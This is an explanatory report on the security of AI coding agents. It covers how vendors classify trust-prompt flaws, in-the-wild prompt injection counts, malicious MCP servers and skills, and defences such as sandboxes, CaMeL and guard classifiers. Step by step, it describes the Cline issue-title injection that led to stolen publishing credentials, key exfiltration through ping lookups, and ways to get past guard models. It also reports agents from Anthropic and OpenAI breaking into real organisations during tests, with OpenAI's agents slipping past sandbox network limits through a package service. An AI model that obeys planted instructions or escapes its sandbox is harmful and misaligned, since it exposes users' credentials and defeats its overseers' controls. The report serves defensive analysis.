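Claude Code gave a much stronger warning when a project tried to turn off approval prompts. It showed a second dialog in red, with "No, exit" already selected. It gave no such warning when a project approved its own servers, even though a server starts without any decision by the model. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces, and that the additional warning on one doesn't mean a boundary is missing on the other. Anthropic now documents a separate approval prompt for a project's servers, but some sessions skip it. The prompt protects users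 only if a project can no longer approve its own servers in advance.

When a user decides whether to trust a project, a dialog cannot show what a collaborator will add to it later. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how Claude Code and Codex loaded changed settings from a project the user had already trusted, without asking again. In Codex, such settings could affect the sandbox and the approval rules. Codex already computed a fingerprint of the project's configuration, which OpenAI could use to cancel the earlier approval whenever the configuration changed.

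Refusing to trust a project may not be practical either. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Gal Weizman of the security company Forever says that a developer can't use an AI tool on a project without trusting the project, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". His team found that one click on a link to a project's web page could let the page read the rest of the disk in VS Code, Codex and Claude Desktop. Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports, citing the trust prompt.

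Consent is a weak answer to that attack. VS Code and Claude Desktop had a check meant to confine such a page to its project folder, but the page got around it by starting a background script that the check didn't cover. A user who trusted the project could reasonably have expected the vendor's check to work. VS Code, which does better than Cursor on automatic tasks, still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

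The vendors' argument is strongest for risks that the dialog describes, because the user often knows better than the vendor where a project came from. It is much weaker when code runs before the user has answered, or affects more than the dialog suggested. In those cases only the vendor knew about the risk, and it can remove the risk for everyone with one change.

### What the label changes

When a vendor accepts a report as a vulnerability, the flaw normally receives an identifier in the public CVE catalogue, a severity score out of 10, a patch and an advisory to users. Companies use the identifier to check whether they run an affected version. Behaviour that the vendor calls intended gets at most a line in the documentation, which users have to find themselves.

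A flaw reported to several vendors shows how much use of the label "vulnerability" can vary. When a developer opened a project on Windows, Cursor looked for the version-control program Git and could run a file named `git.exe` from the project's folder. An attacker could give any program that name and publish it in a repository. The AI security firm Mindgard reported this to Cursor in December 2025 and stresses that the attack needed no prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026) compares it with similar reports from the security company Cymulate.

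| Product | Vendor's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Paid a bounty, then lowered the severity to "low" | No fix by 4 June 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Valid | No fix by 4 June 2026 |
| Codex desktop app | Not applicable | No fix by 4 June 2026 |
| Cursor CLI | Informative, meaning no security impact | No fix by 4 June 2026 |
| Cursor editor | Outside the scope of its bounty programme | Fix confirmed in August 2026 |

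OpenAI reasoned that an attacker who can replace `git.exe` already has access to the system. But in the reported attack, the file arrives with a repository that the developer downloads, so the attacker does not need earlier access. There is also a precedent for calling this a vulnerability, because a similar flaw in a Git login tool received an identifier and a fix in 2020.

Cursor's answer concerned its bounty programme, which decides whether a researcher gets paid, not whether the product has a vulnerability. Other organisations can also judge that. Mindgard published the details on 14 July 2026, after its requests for an update had gone unanswered for months. Three days later, the security company VulnCheck issued a vulnerability identifier with a severity of 8.8 in *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026). The same day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA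 rated the technical impact as "total".

An identifier issued without the vendor's help can leave users without information they need. VulnCheck's record listed only version 3.2.16, the last version Mindgard had tested, as affected, and it named no fixed version. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer wrote that their company's security team had paused use of Cursor because it could find no official statement to check. Press reports had quoted a Cursor spokesperson saying that Cursor had dealt with the issue on 13 July, but the customer said that press coverage can't replace a vendor's statement in most security reviews.

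In August, Cursor added the missing information to its statement and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. It also confirmed to the customer that it had changed how the editor finds Git, and accepted the criticism of its communication. The change improved the code for everyone, including people who never turn on Workspace Trust. Cursor's original statement, by contrast, had presented that setting as the control for customers worried about malicious repositories.

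Cursor fixed another flaw without calling it a vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Manifold Security found a way for a project to run commands through Cursor's command-line agent before the user had answered the trust prompt. The attack worked when the developer started the agent in a separate copy of the project, which is meant to protect the developer's own files. Cursor fixed the flaw within three days of Manifold's report in July 2026, then closed the report as informative and published no advisory.

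Cursor argued that the attack required the user to open a hostile repository. A 2025 flaw that let a project start an attacker's server also required this, but it received a vulnerability identifier and a severity score of 8.8. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-48124* describes a third case, in which Cursor ran a project's hooks without separate approval. That flaw received an identifier and a fix.

So in Cursor's case, the label affected whether users heard about the change more than whether the company made it. Users still running the older command-line agent got no official notice that they should update, or that updating would solve only part of the problem. According to Manifold, the new version still ran the project's setup command outside the sandbox, even if the user had switched the sandbox on.

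### Does paying for each bypass help?

Bug bounties reward researchers who report flaws privately. Anthropic paid Elad Meged in each round as he got past its successive fixes to the Claude Code workflow. Meged told Help Net Security that Anthropic was right to pay and had treated him well. But he objects that paying for one specific bug sends a "perverse signal" that the matter is closed, when the design that allowed the bug remains. He prefers Google's description of its own change as an "Update to the Trust Model", because it identifies the design as the problem.

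Adversa makes a similar complaint about the settings a project can supply to Claude Code. It counts three patches in six months, each fixing only the setting someone had reported, and argues that Anthropic should have reviewed all such settings together. It proposes that Claude Code ignore settings that approve servers when they come from the project itself, so that a repository could no longer approve its own servers.

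There are still good reasons to pay for each bypass. Every patch closes a route that a criminal could have used, and a researcher who expects payment has a reason to test whether the patch works. A company can verify a specific bug by reproducing it, but it may argue for months about whether a design is unsound and never agree on when the problem is solved. If Anthropic had paid only for the first report, it might not have learned that Meged could get past the later fixes.

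A company can pay for the bug and also record which assumption it exposed. If researchers keep earning bounties by breaking the same assumption, the company has evidence that it should change the design. Redesigning can be expensive, because a change like Google's disrupts existing pipelines. A company that counts only closed reports has little reason to make such a change.

### What the law requires of vendors

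The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include software as well as devices. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) reproduces two that bear on this dispute. Manufacturers must bring products to market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with a "secure by default configuration". They can depart from the secure-default requirement only by agreement with a business customer, for a product made to that customer's needs. The Act is in force, but as adopted, most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027.

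The requirement for a secure default could apply even when a vendor calls the behaviour intended, so a regulator wouldn't first have to decide whether Cursor's default is a vulnerability. Telling users how to turn on Workspace Trust would be a weak defence, because the requirement concerns the product as the manufacturer supplies it. But the Act applies these requirements "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. A vendor could argue that a coding tool has to run project code to be useful, and the Act's wording doesn't specify whether a trust dialog would be enough.

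Britain's National Cyber Security Centre addresses language models more directly, but it has only offered advice, which doesn't oblige anyone to change an unsafe default. A designer who followed David C's advice and assumed that an attacker could use all the agent's tools would find it hard to justify a default that gives the agent more tools than its task needs.

Customers who share responsibility for an agent's security need to know what its developer has tested. MIT's AI Agent Index records what developers disclose about their products. For ServiceNow's agents, it lists a bug bounty programme and controls over who can use an agent and what data the agent can reach. It found no published information on sandboxing, which risks the company had evaluated, or the results of internal or outside safety tests. ServiceNow may have run such tests or shared results privately, and one entry can't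 represent the industry. Even so, customers deciding whether to keep the agent discovery defaults can consider AppOmni's attack but, based on the index, have no published ServiceNow test to compare with it.

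## How often are these weaknesses exploited outside the laboratory?

Nobody knows how often attackers exploit these weaknesses outside the laboratory. Researchers have demonstrated dozens of attacks on agents, and people have planted instructions for AI systems on thousands of public web pages. Few published cases have known victims, and fewer still depended on an agent following instructions in text it had read.

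Reports often fail to distinguish between attacks that researchers have demonstrated, attacks attempted in the wild, and attacks that succeeded against known victims. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), which summarises a paper by the vendor Noma Security, lists dangerous combinations of agent capabilities "seen in the wild" and links each to a real incident. One of these incidents is ForcedLeak, the attack on Salesforce's agent through a web form. Noma's researchers carried it out, so it counts as a demonstration.

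Most of the attacks described so far do too, including the ServiceNow theft, EchoLeak and Meged's attacks on build pipelines. They prove that such attacks can work, but a criminal who can get the same data with an ordinary phishing email may never try one.

### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026, Google published a search of the public web for indirect prompt injections. The search used Common Crawl, an archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. Google picked out pages with common attack phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether the text looked out of place, and had people check the results. The last two steps were needed because most pages with such phrases were articles and papers about prompt injection.

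Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners asked AI assistants to change their tone as a prank, and businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them. One site lured agents to a page that never finished loading. Google found a few attempts to steal data and several pages with commands to delete the user's files, which it thought unlikely to work. It saw little use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

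Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so this could mean a rise from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots.

Google's search would miss many serious attacks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and it can't reach private mailboxes or support tickets. The search also relied on known phrases, so it could miss attacks like the EchoLeak email, which was worded like a message to a human. Google also didn't test whether any agent had obeyed the text it found.

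The security vendor Forcepoint published its own findings the same week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one page that contained a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and full instructions for making the payment, and others that told agents to delete files or hand over an API key. Forcepoint concluded from the detail in the PayPal text that its author meant it for immediate use. That may be right, but it doesn't show that any agent made the payment. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling.

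Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 injections, roughly one per 78,000 addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that visitors never see. An agent opening pages at random would rarely encounter an injection, but agents find pages through searches and messages, both of which attackers can influence.

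### What Check Point's detections measured

Check Point sells tools that screen text for attacks on language models. Its detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, and in May they approached 1% of everything it observed. Detections of short ones stayed roughly level.

Check Point takes this as a sign that indirect injection is increasing, because web pages, documents and tool results tend to reach a model in large blocks. The inference is reasonable, but length alone doesn't establish who wrote an input, since a user can also paste in a long jailbreak. Long inputs also contain more text that a detector could wrongly flag, so false alarms could account for part of the rise.

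Even if every detection was correct, the 1% measures only how often Check Point saw an attack, whether or not it worked. Check Point Research writes that injection has moved into "routine use". If this refers to attempts, it is compatible with Google's finding that most injection authors were experimenting or playing pranks.

### How many MCP servers and skills are malicious?

Between July and October 2026, the vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components, including MCP servers, agent skills and packages from two large code libraries. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious.

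The 22% is a share of the servers Ox flagged, not of all MCP servers. If Ox had examined 100,000 servers and flagged 1,000, then 220 of them would contain injection or poisoning, which is 0.22% of the total. If it had flagged 10,000, the share would be 2.2%. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number flagged, so readers can't work out the share of all examined servers from its account.

The security vendor Island used a broader denominator and found at least one sign of manipulation in about 3.3% of the server builds it scanned. Check Point found security weaknesses in 40% of 10,000 servers, but these are usually mistakes that an attacker could use, not evidence of a hostile publisher.

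Ox's figures are more useful for comparing attack methods. Among flagged MCP servers, 16% ran code during installation or loading and 22% used text. For skills, the figures were 0% and 26%. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would therefore miss many of these components. Ox also reports that 82% of the flagged components were malicious in the first version it observed. A harness that compared a tool's description with the approved one would not catch those.

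Counts of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's main marketplace, differ even more. gentic.news reports figures from the security firm Koi Security, and Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier* reports figures from another firm, Antiy. Snyk, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, published two counts from one survey. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the antivirus company ESET looked far beyond ClawHub.

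| Who counted | Skills examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, January 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341, of which 335 came from one campaign |
| Antiy | ClawHub | Skills in the ClawHavoc campaign | 1,184 |
| Check Point | OpenClaw's skill store | Skills in the ClawHavoc campaign | 44 |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Skills with any security flaw | 1,467 |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Malicious payloads that a person confirmed | 76 |
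| ESET, first half of 2026 | 900,000 in public repositories | Skills blocked as malicious | Rose from about 600 to over 3,000 |

Snyk's larger figure includes non-malicious skills whose developers left a key in the code or handled credentials carelessly. That figure is about 19 times the number of malicious payloads Snyk confirmed.

The three figures for single campaigns are harder to reconcile. Koi's audit covered one month, and Antiy may have included skills that appeared later or that the marketplace had already removed. Check Point's 44 skills may be only one wave. The firms may also have used different rules for grouping skills into campaigns. The safest conclusion is that at least several hundred malicious skills reached ClawHub in early 2026, most of them from very few publishers.

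ESET's final figure is about one in 300 of the skills it examined, far below Koi's 12%. The difference is plausible because ESET searched many repositories, while Koi examined one marketplace during an attack on it.

None of these counts gives the number of victims. Check Point says that people downloaded the 44 ClawHavoc skills more than 12,500 times and that each download installed a program for stealing credentials. But researchers had already shown that an OpenClaw registry's download counter could be manipulated, and one person may download several skills.

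### What criminals sell and discuss

In late July 2026, the security vendor Proofpoint reported that criminals were advertising tools for indirect prompt injection on closed forums. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reported that subscriptions started at about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), published in August, draws on Proofpoint's findings, so it is not independent evidence.

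An advertisement shows that a seller expects buyers, but not that the tool works. Criminals have bought disappointing AI products before. WormGPT, a chatbot sold for crime, had about 19,000 customers, but Check Point found that cybercriminals came to regard such services as technically weak.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and MCP rose by 67% on 16 underground forums that Bitsight followed from February to August 2026. This figure also measures interest rather than attacks. Because it combines three subjects, it can't show how much discussion of indirect injection grew. Some of the mentions may concern agents that criminals run themselves.

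Criminals also use instruction files on their own agents. Check Point reports that the attacker in a breach of Mexican government agencies put hacking instructions in a `CLAUDE.md` file so that every new session would follow them. Sellers now offer such files ready-made. In these cases the person running the agent is misusing it, so they shouldn't count as attacks on somebody else's agent.

Criminals have also adapted more conventional attacks to agents. A campaign called FakeGit spread malware through about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. Another tool on sale, MONST3R-AI, scans targets for weaknesses using stolen API keys, so the keys' owners pay for the scans.

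Some of those keys may come from agents' settings files. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code, the harness can save the command, including any key in it, to a local settings file. Check Point scanned about 46,500 published code packages and found that 428 included this file by accident. About one in 13 of those files, or roughly 33, contained working credentials, which were exposed without anyone misleading a model.

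### Incidents with known victims

The clearest damage to outsiders came when agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations during the developers' own tests. Planted text didn't cause those break-ins.

Attackers have also succeeded through ordinary software flaws and trusted files. The US government lists a flaw in Langflow, a program for building agents, among those that attackers are known to have exploited. In May 2026 a self-spreading program called Megalodon hit more than 5,500 code repositories in an afternoon, according to Check Point. It could spread and steal credentials without influencing a model's output. It installed itself in Claude Code and other coding tools to survive a restart, which Check Point sees as confirmation of the danger it had found in Claude Code's project files.

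The best-supported case in which an agent's reading was a necessary step involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's maintainers had set up Claude to sort new issues on GitHub, and the workflow copied each issue's title into the model's prompt. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that this gave any GitHub user a route to the project's publishing credentials:

1. The attacker opened an issue whose title contained instructions.
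2. The agent followed them and installed a package that ran the attacker's code on the temporary machine.
3. That code altered the cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse to save time.
4. The job that published new versions of Cline loaded the altered files, which could then steal its credentials.

Khan reported the flaw in January 2026 and published it on 9 February, after which Cline removed the workflow. On 17 February someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines without asking. People downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in the eight or so hours it was available. OpenClaw is not malware, so the harm was small compared with what the attacker could have done with the same access.

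Cline confirmed the unauthorised release and the stolen credential. The evidence that the agent was involved comes mainly from Khan, who said that another person had found his test and used the method against Cline before he published it. An outsider couldn't normally run code in that job, so the attacker got in because the agent followed the attacker's instructions. The evidence is strong, but it is a reconstruction from the workflow and its traces rather than a full public record of what the model read and did.

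Other cases are harder to judge. Microsoft found 50 examples of "Summarize with AI" links with hidden instructions, from 31 legitimate companies trying to influence recommendations. One click could make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Check Point counts this as real exploitation of memory. The companies certainly attempted it, but the number of links doesn't show how many assistants stored the instruction or whether anyone made a worse decision as a result.

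Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its platform containing text meant to mislead the AI that checks for malicious code. This was also an attempt by real adversaries, though their target was a detector, not an agent with tools.

### Why the true rate is unknown

An agent that obeys planted text uses its normal tools and its owner's account, so the log may show routine actions, such as sending an email or changing a record. Noma found that defenders can see when a skill enters the context and what the agent does later, but that linking an action to a particular instruction "comes down to guesswork". Calls to MCP servers are easier to record, but the record doesn't identify the sentence that led the model to make the call. Investigators would need the context from that moment, and the harness may since have replaced the attacker's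 words with a summary.

Victims may also fail to notice that attackers used AI. In most of the intrusions where Check Point found AI use, the attackers' mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring had revealed it, not the victim's defences.

Companies that do discover an attack have little reason to publish the details. Some must report a loss of personal data, but they can often call it unauthorised access without explaining what an agent read beforehand. Cline's case became public partly because anyone could inspect the project's workflow and a researcher had already described the attack. Outsiders would have nothing to examine after a theft from one employee's mailbox.

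Most of the available counts come from firms that sell protection. These firms benefit from broad definitions of "malicious" and from headlines about real attacks, which can make the problem look larger. But their scanners mainly detect known patterns, and the firms can't see inside most companies' agents, so they may miss the most effective attacks.

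## Which settings and designs limit the damage, and what do they cost?

Nobody knows how often attackers will strike, so an agent's owner can't choose protections based on how likely an attack is. It is more useful to compare what each protection depends on. Blocking outgoing traffic works no matter what an attacker has gotten the model to attempt. A design that tracks untrusted data works if its developers got the tracking and the rules right. A guard model, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, works if the attacker can't fool it too. An approval prompt works only if a busy person reads it carefully.

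### Limits that hold even if the model is fooled

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an ordinary program. The model may request anything, but a component outside its control, called a reference monitor, checks each request against a written policy before it is carried out. This protects against the model's own mistakes as well as attacks, but only if every route to a file, a network or an account passes through the check.

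NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, based on six months of attacks on agents by the company's red team, recommends several such limits. One is to match the agent's permissions to those of the person making the request. The team found agents that held individual employees' credentials and accepted requests from any authorised user on the internal network. If the agent instead passes on the requester's identity, the mail server or database can apply its existing rules for that person.

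Even an agent limited to the permissions of the person who starts it can misuse all of them, as the ServiceNow theft showed, so an agent that sorts tickets should have less access than the administrator who starts it. That access is hard to set in advance because an agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task may change halfway through. A phone app, by contrast, does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it.

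In a sandbox, the operating system lets the agent's commands use only certain files and programs, so a misled agent can't open a login key stored elsewhere. A list of permitted commands is a poor substitute, because a coding agent needs to run tests and install packages, and an attacker can use either to run their own code. A sandbox doesn't protect the files its owner puts inside it, or the accounts the agent reaches through other tools. Pirch and colleagues found that small mistakes in a sandbox were enough to let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration. IronClaw runs its built-in tools in a sandbox, but not the tools it calls through an MCP server.

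Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and a tool that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. But a sandbox can also save work. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that letting sandboxed commands run without approval cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

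Outbound limits block every connection except those to listed addresses. Where a company had set these limits up well, NVIDIA's team couldn't connect directly to the agent's machine and had to do everything through the agent. The team had to get past output filters and start again whenever the agent began to refuse, so the attacks were slower and less reliable, but still possible.

The limits also have to cover indirect routes for sending data out. Before a computer can contact a site by name, it sends the name to a name server to get the site's numerical address, and that name can carry data. In one attack on Claude Code, text hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys, put them into a name, and look up that name with `ping`, a command for testing connections. The attacker received the lookup and could read the keys from it. Claude Code asked for approval before running many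 commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had allowed `ping` to run without approval.

OpenAI's agents found a larger gap before they broke into Hugging Face. Their sandboxes blocked direct connections to the internet but allowed a shared service for downloading software packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents got that service to make internet requests for them. They could also write to it, so agents in separate sandboxes used it to exchange messages. An approved service that fetches whatever it is asked for can be used to reach sites that aren't on the approved list, as one of Microsoft's own services was in EchoLeak.

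Limiting which addresses an agent can contact interferes with some jobs more than others. An agent that files invoices may need to reach only a few addresses, but one that does research on the web needs thousands, and an allowed list that long will probably include services an attacker can use.

Secrets need their own protection. Even where outbound limits held, NVIDIA's team led agents step by step to reveal several secrets in the chat. Developers often put keys in environment variables to keep them off the disk, but an agent that can run commands can print those variables. NVIDIA recommends short-lived tokens with narrow rights and a secrets manager, a separate program that gives a key only to the process that needs it. A misled agent can still misuse an account during the task, but an attacker who steals the token can't use it for long. These measures require extra setup, and a long task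 may stop when its token expires.

Amp and Kiro could run an attacker's code because they could edit their own settings. Shell start-up files and Git's configuration carry the same risk, since other programs may run commands stored in them. NVIDIA therefore advises using the operating system to let the agent write files only in a folder from which nothing runs. The agent can still damage the documents in that folder, and a person has to install its tools.

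Long-term memory needs similar protection. In an attack called SpAIware, instructions in a web page or document got into the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the app sent each of the user's conversations to the attacker in the address of an invisible image. Protecting the memory would have stopped this, as would limiting which servers the app could contact.

All these limits control what an agent can reach, but not what it does with what it is allowed to use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks and finds that only about half involved excessive privileges, but all involved information flowing somewhere it shouldn't.

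### Designs that separate reading from acting

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this design and also tracks where each piece of data came from.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a small task in which a user wants the assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at three o'clock.

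1. The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a plan as a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the plan. It reads the channel and tags the messages with their source and with who may see them.
3. The quarantined model receives the messages and returns a single value in a fixed format, in this case an email address.
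4. The interpreter stores the address with a tag showing that it came from untrusted text.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tool, its inputs and their tags against a policy, and then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel telling any AI that reads it to send the whole chat history to an outside address. The plan has no such step, and the quarantined model can't add one. The attacker can still try to make the quarantined model return a false address for Bob. A policy can use the tags to block messages to any address from an untrusted source, but this would block Bob's real address as well as the false one, because both come from the same channel. The owner would need a more precise rule, such as accepting any address that also appears in the company directory.

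Strict policies can stop the agent from doing its job. Wang and colleagues report that CaMeL achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in its evaluation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) covers only AgentDojo's banking tasks, where turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share that CaMeL completed. Banking is a hard case for such checks because an agent that pays a bill has to take the amount and the account number from the bill, which is untrusted text.

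CaMeL also requires tool developers to describe each tool's output format in advance, because it writes its plan before seeing any results. An ordinary agent can work out the format from the result itself. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the method to several agents working together, found these descriptions necessary for reasonable performance but calls writing them a modest, one-time effort.

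Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's "provable" security lacks a formal proof covering all the programs its model might write, and they found two gaps in its tracking. First, CaMeL tags a value only when the plan changes it. Suppose a plan starts with a public note that a customer is rich and deletes the note only if the customer's secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the note stays public and a later step may send it out, although it now reveals something about the balance. Second, CaMeL can retry after a refusal. A refusal may depend on a secret, so repeated retries can reveal the secret bit by bit. An attacker can't directly request a plan with such a gap, because the attacker's text never reaches the model that writes the plan.

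Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on a small programming language in which every value carries a label that each step updates. They used a proof-checking program to verify that the language enforces these labels, though the proof doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. Randori, with its checks always on, completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

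This suggests that much of CaMeL's disadvantage in banking came from its design rather than from tracking itself. The result covers only one group of tasks, though. The proof shows that the software enforces the labels, but a careless policy may still permit a harmful payment.

CaMeL applies its policies while the plan is running, so an agent may work for an hour before the last step breaks a rule. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs. For example, a company may require its incident response team's approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT can detect a plan that leaves out the approval and give the privileged model the sequence of steps that breaks the rule, so that the model can repair the plan. CaMeLoT has to simplify loops to check them, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

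When a language model combines several sources, nobody can yet tell which of them shaped a particular sentence, so all of these tracking systems have to give the result the labels of every source. After a few steps, nearly everything may count as both secret and untrusted. An owner can permit exceptions, such as trusting a supplier's signed documentation for one purpose, but a signature only shows who wrote a document, and following it may still be unsafe.

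### What a guard model catches and misses

Guard models fit more easily into existing products because they don't require a new design. The classifier in Claude Code's Auto mode is the best documented example. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. The classifier reviews most other actions before they run, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

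The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results, so text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's explanations, because a misled agent might argue convincingly for a harmful action. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds any.

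Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest "always allow" rules, such as permission to run any Python program. These rules would otherwise let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

The review has a fast stage that blocks anything that looks doubtful and a slower stage that rechecks what the first one blocked. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

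| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool pleasant to use but increases the number of misses. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The 17% is rough because it is based on only 52 cases.

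Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, which inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate for these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. The test included attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the gain didn't come only from patching known examples.

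The test in which no planted instruction succeeded against Auto mode in 72 scenarios is weaker evidence for the guard than it seems. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the guard off, so there were very few successful attacks for it to prevent. OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar mode called Auto-review, is a better example of how much a guard can help. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review on, a reduction of more than two thirds. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

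NVIDIA's red team is more sceptical. It regularly defeated both judge models and instructions in the system prompt by presenting harmful requests as debugging or hiding attacks in routine jobs such as installing a package. A judge that blocked every test run or installation would be useless to developers, so judges tend to let these through. Johann Rehberger's targeted attack, which got past Auto mode more than half the time, supports the red team's doubts. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

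### How well do people review approval prompts?

Human review has to be good to improve on a guard that misses some attacks. Anthropic reported in its earlier account of Auto mode that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the study in which testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands suggests that many people approve without reading.

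Fatigue seems to be part of the reason. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

Anthropic's figures also give a rough estimate of how much a person would add to the classifier's protection. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Using both together would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so real developers may do better, but they would have to be many times more careful before prompts of this kind added much.

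Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

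Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. These figures suggest the scope creep Wang and colleagues described is common.

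Users pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of the permission requests. Some of the plans must have been rejected for their quality and not their safety, but the rejections show that people read plans. Asking users once to approve a plan may get a more considered answer than asking them forty times to approve commands.

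### Should people or the surrounding system decide?

Wang and colleagues counted how many of the 21 products they examined used each kind of control, and how many research papers proposed one.

| Kind of control | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on files, tools and networks | 16 | 4 |
| Approval while the agent works | 15 | 5 |
| Written rules for the agent | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels on data | 0 | 8 |
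| Automatic checks against the user's intent | 0 | 5 |

The counts are from April 2026, and the last zero is out of date. Auto mode is an automatic check against intent, because it tests whether an action fits what the user requested. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a preview for some customers, and it became the default on most individual and team plans in August. In October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most other Claude apps.

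Wang and colleagues found no trust labels, but they counted only labels that users can see or set. They excluded Salesforce, which labels data inside its platform, because its customers never see the labels. CaMeL's successors don't change the count because they are research systems that their developers have tested on benchmarks.

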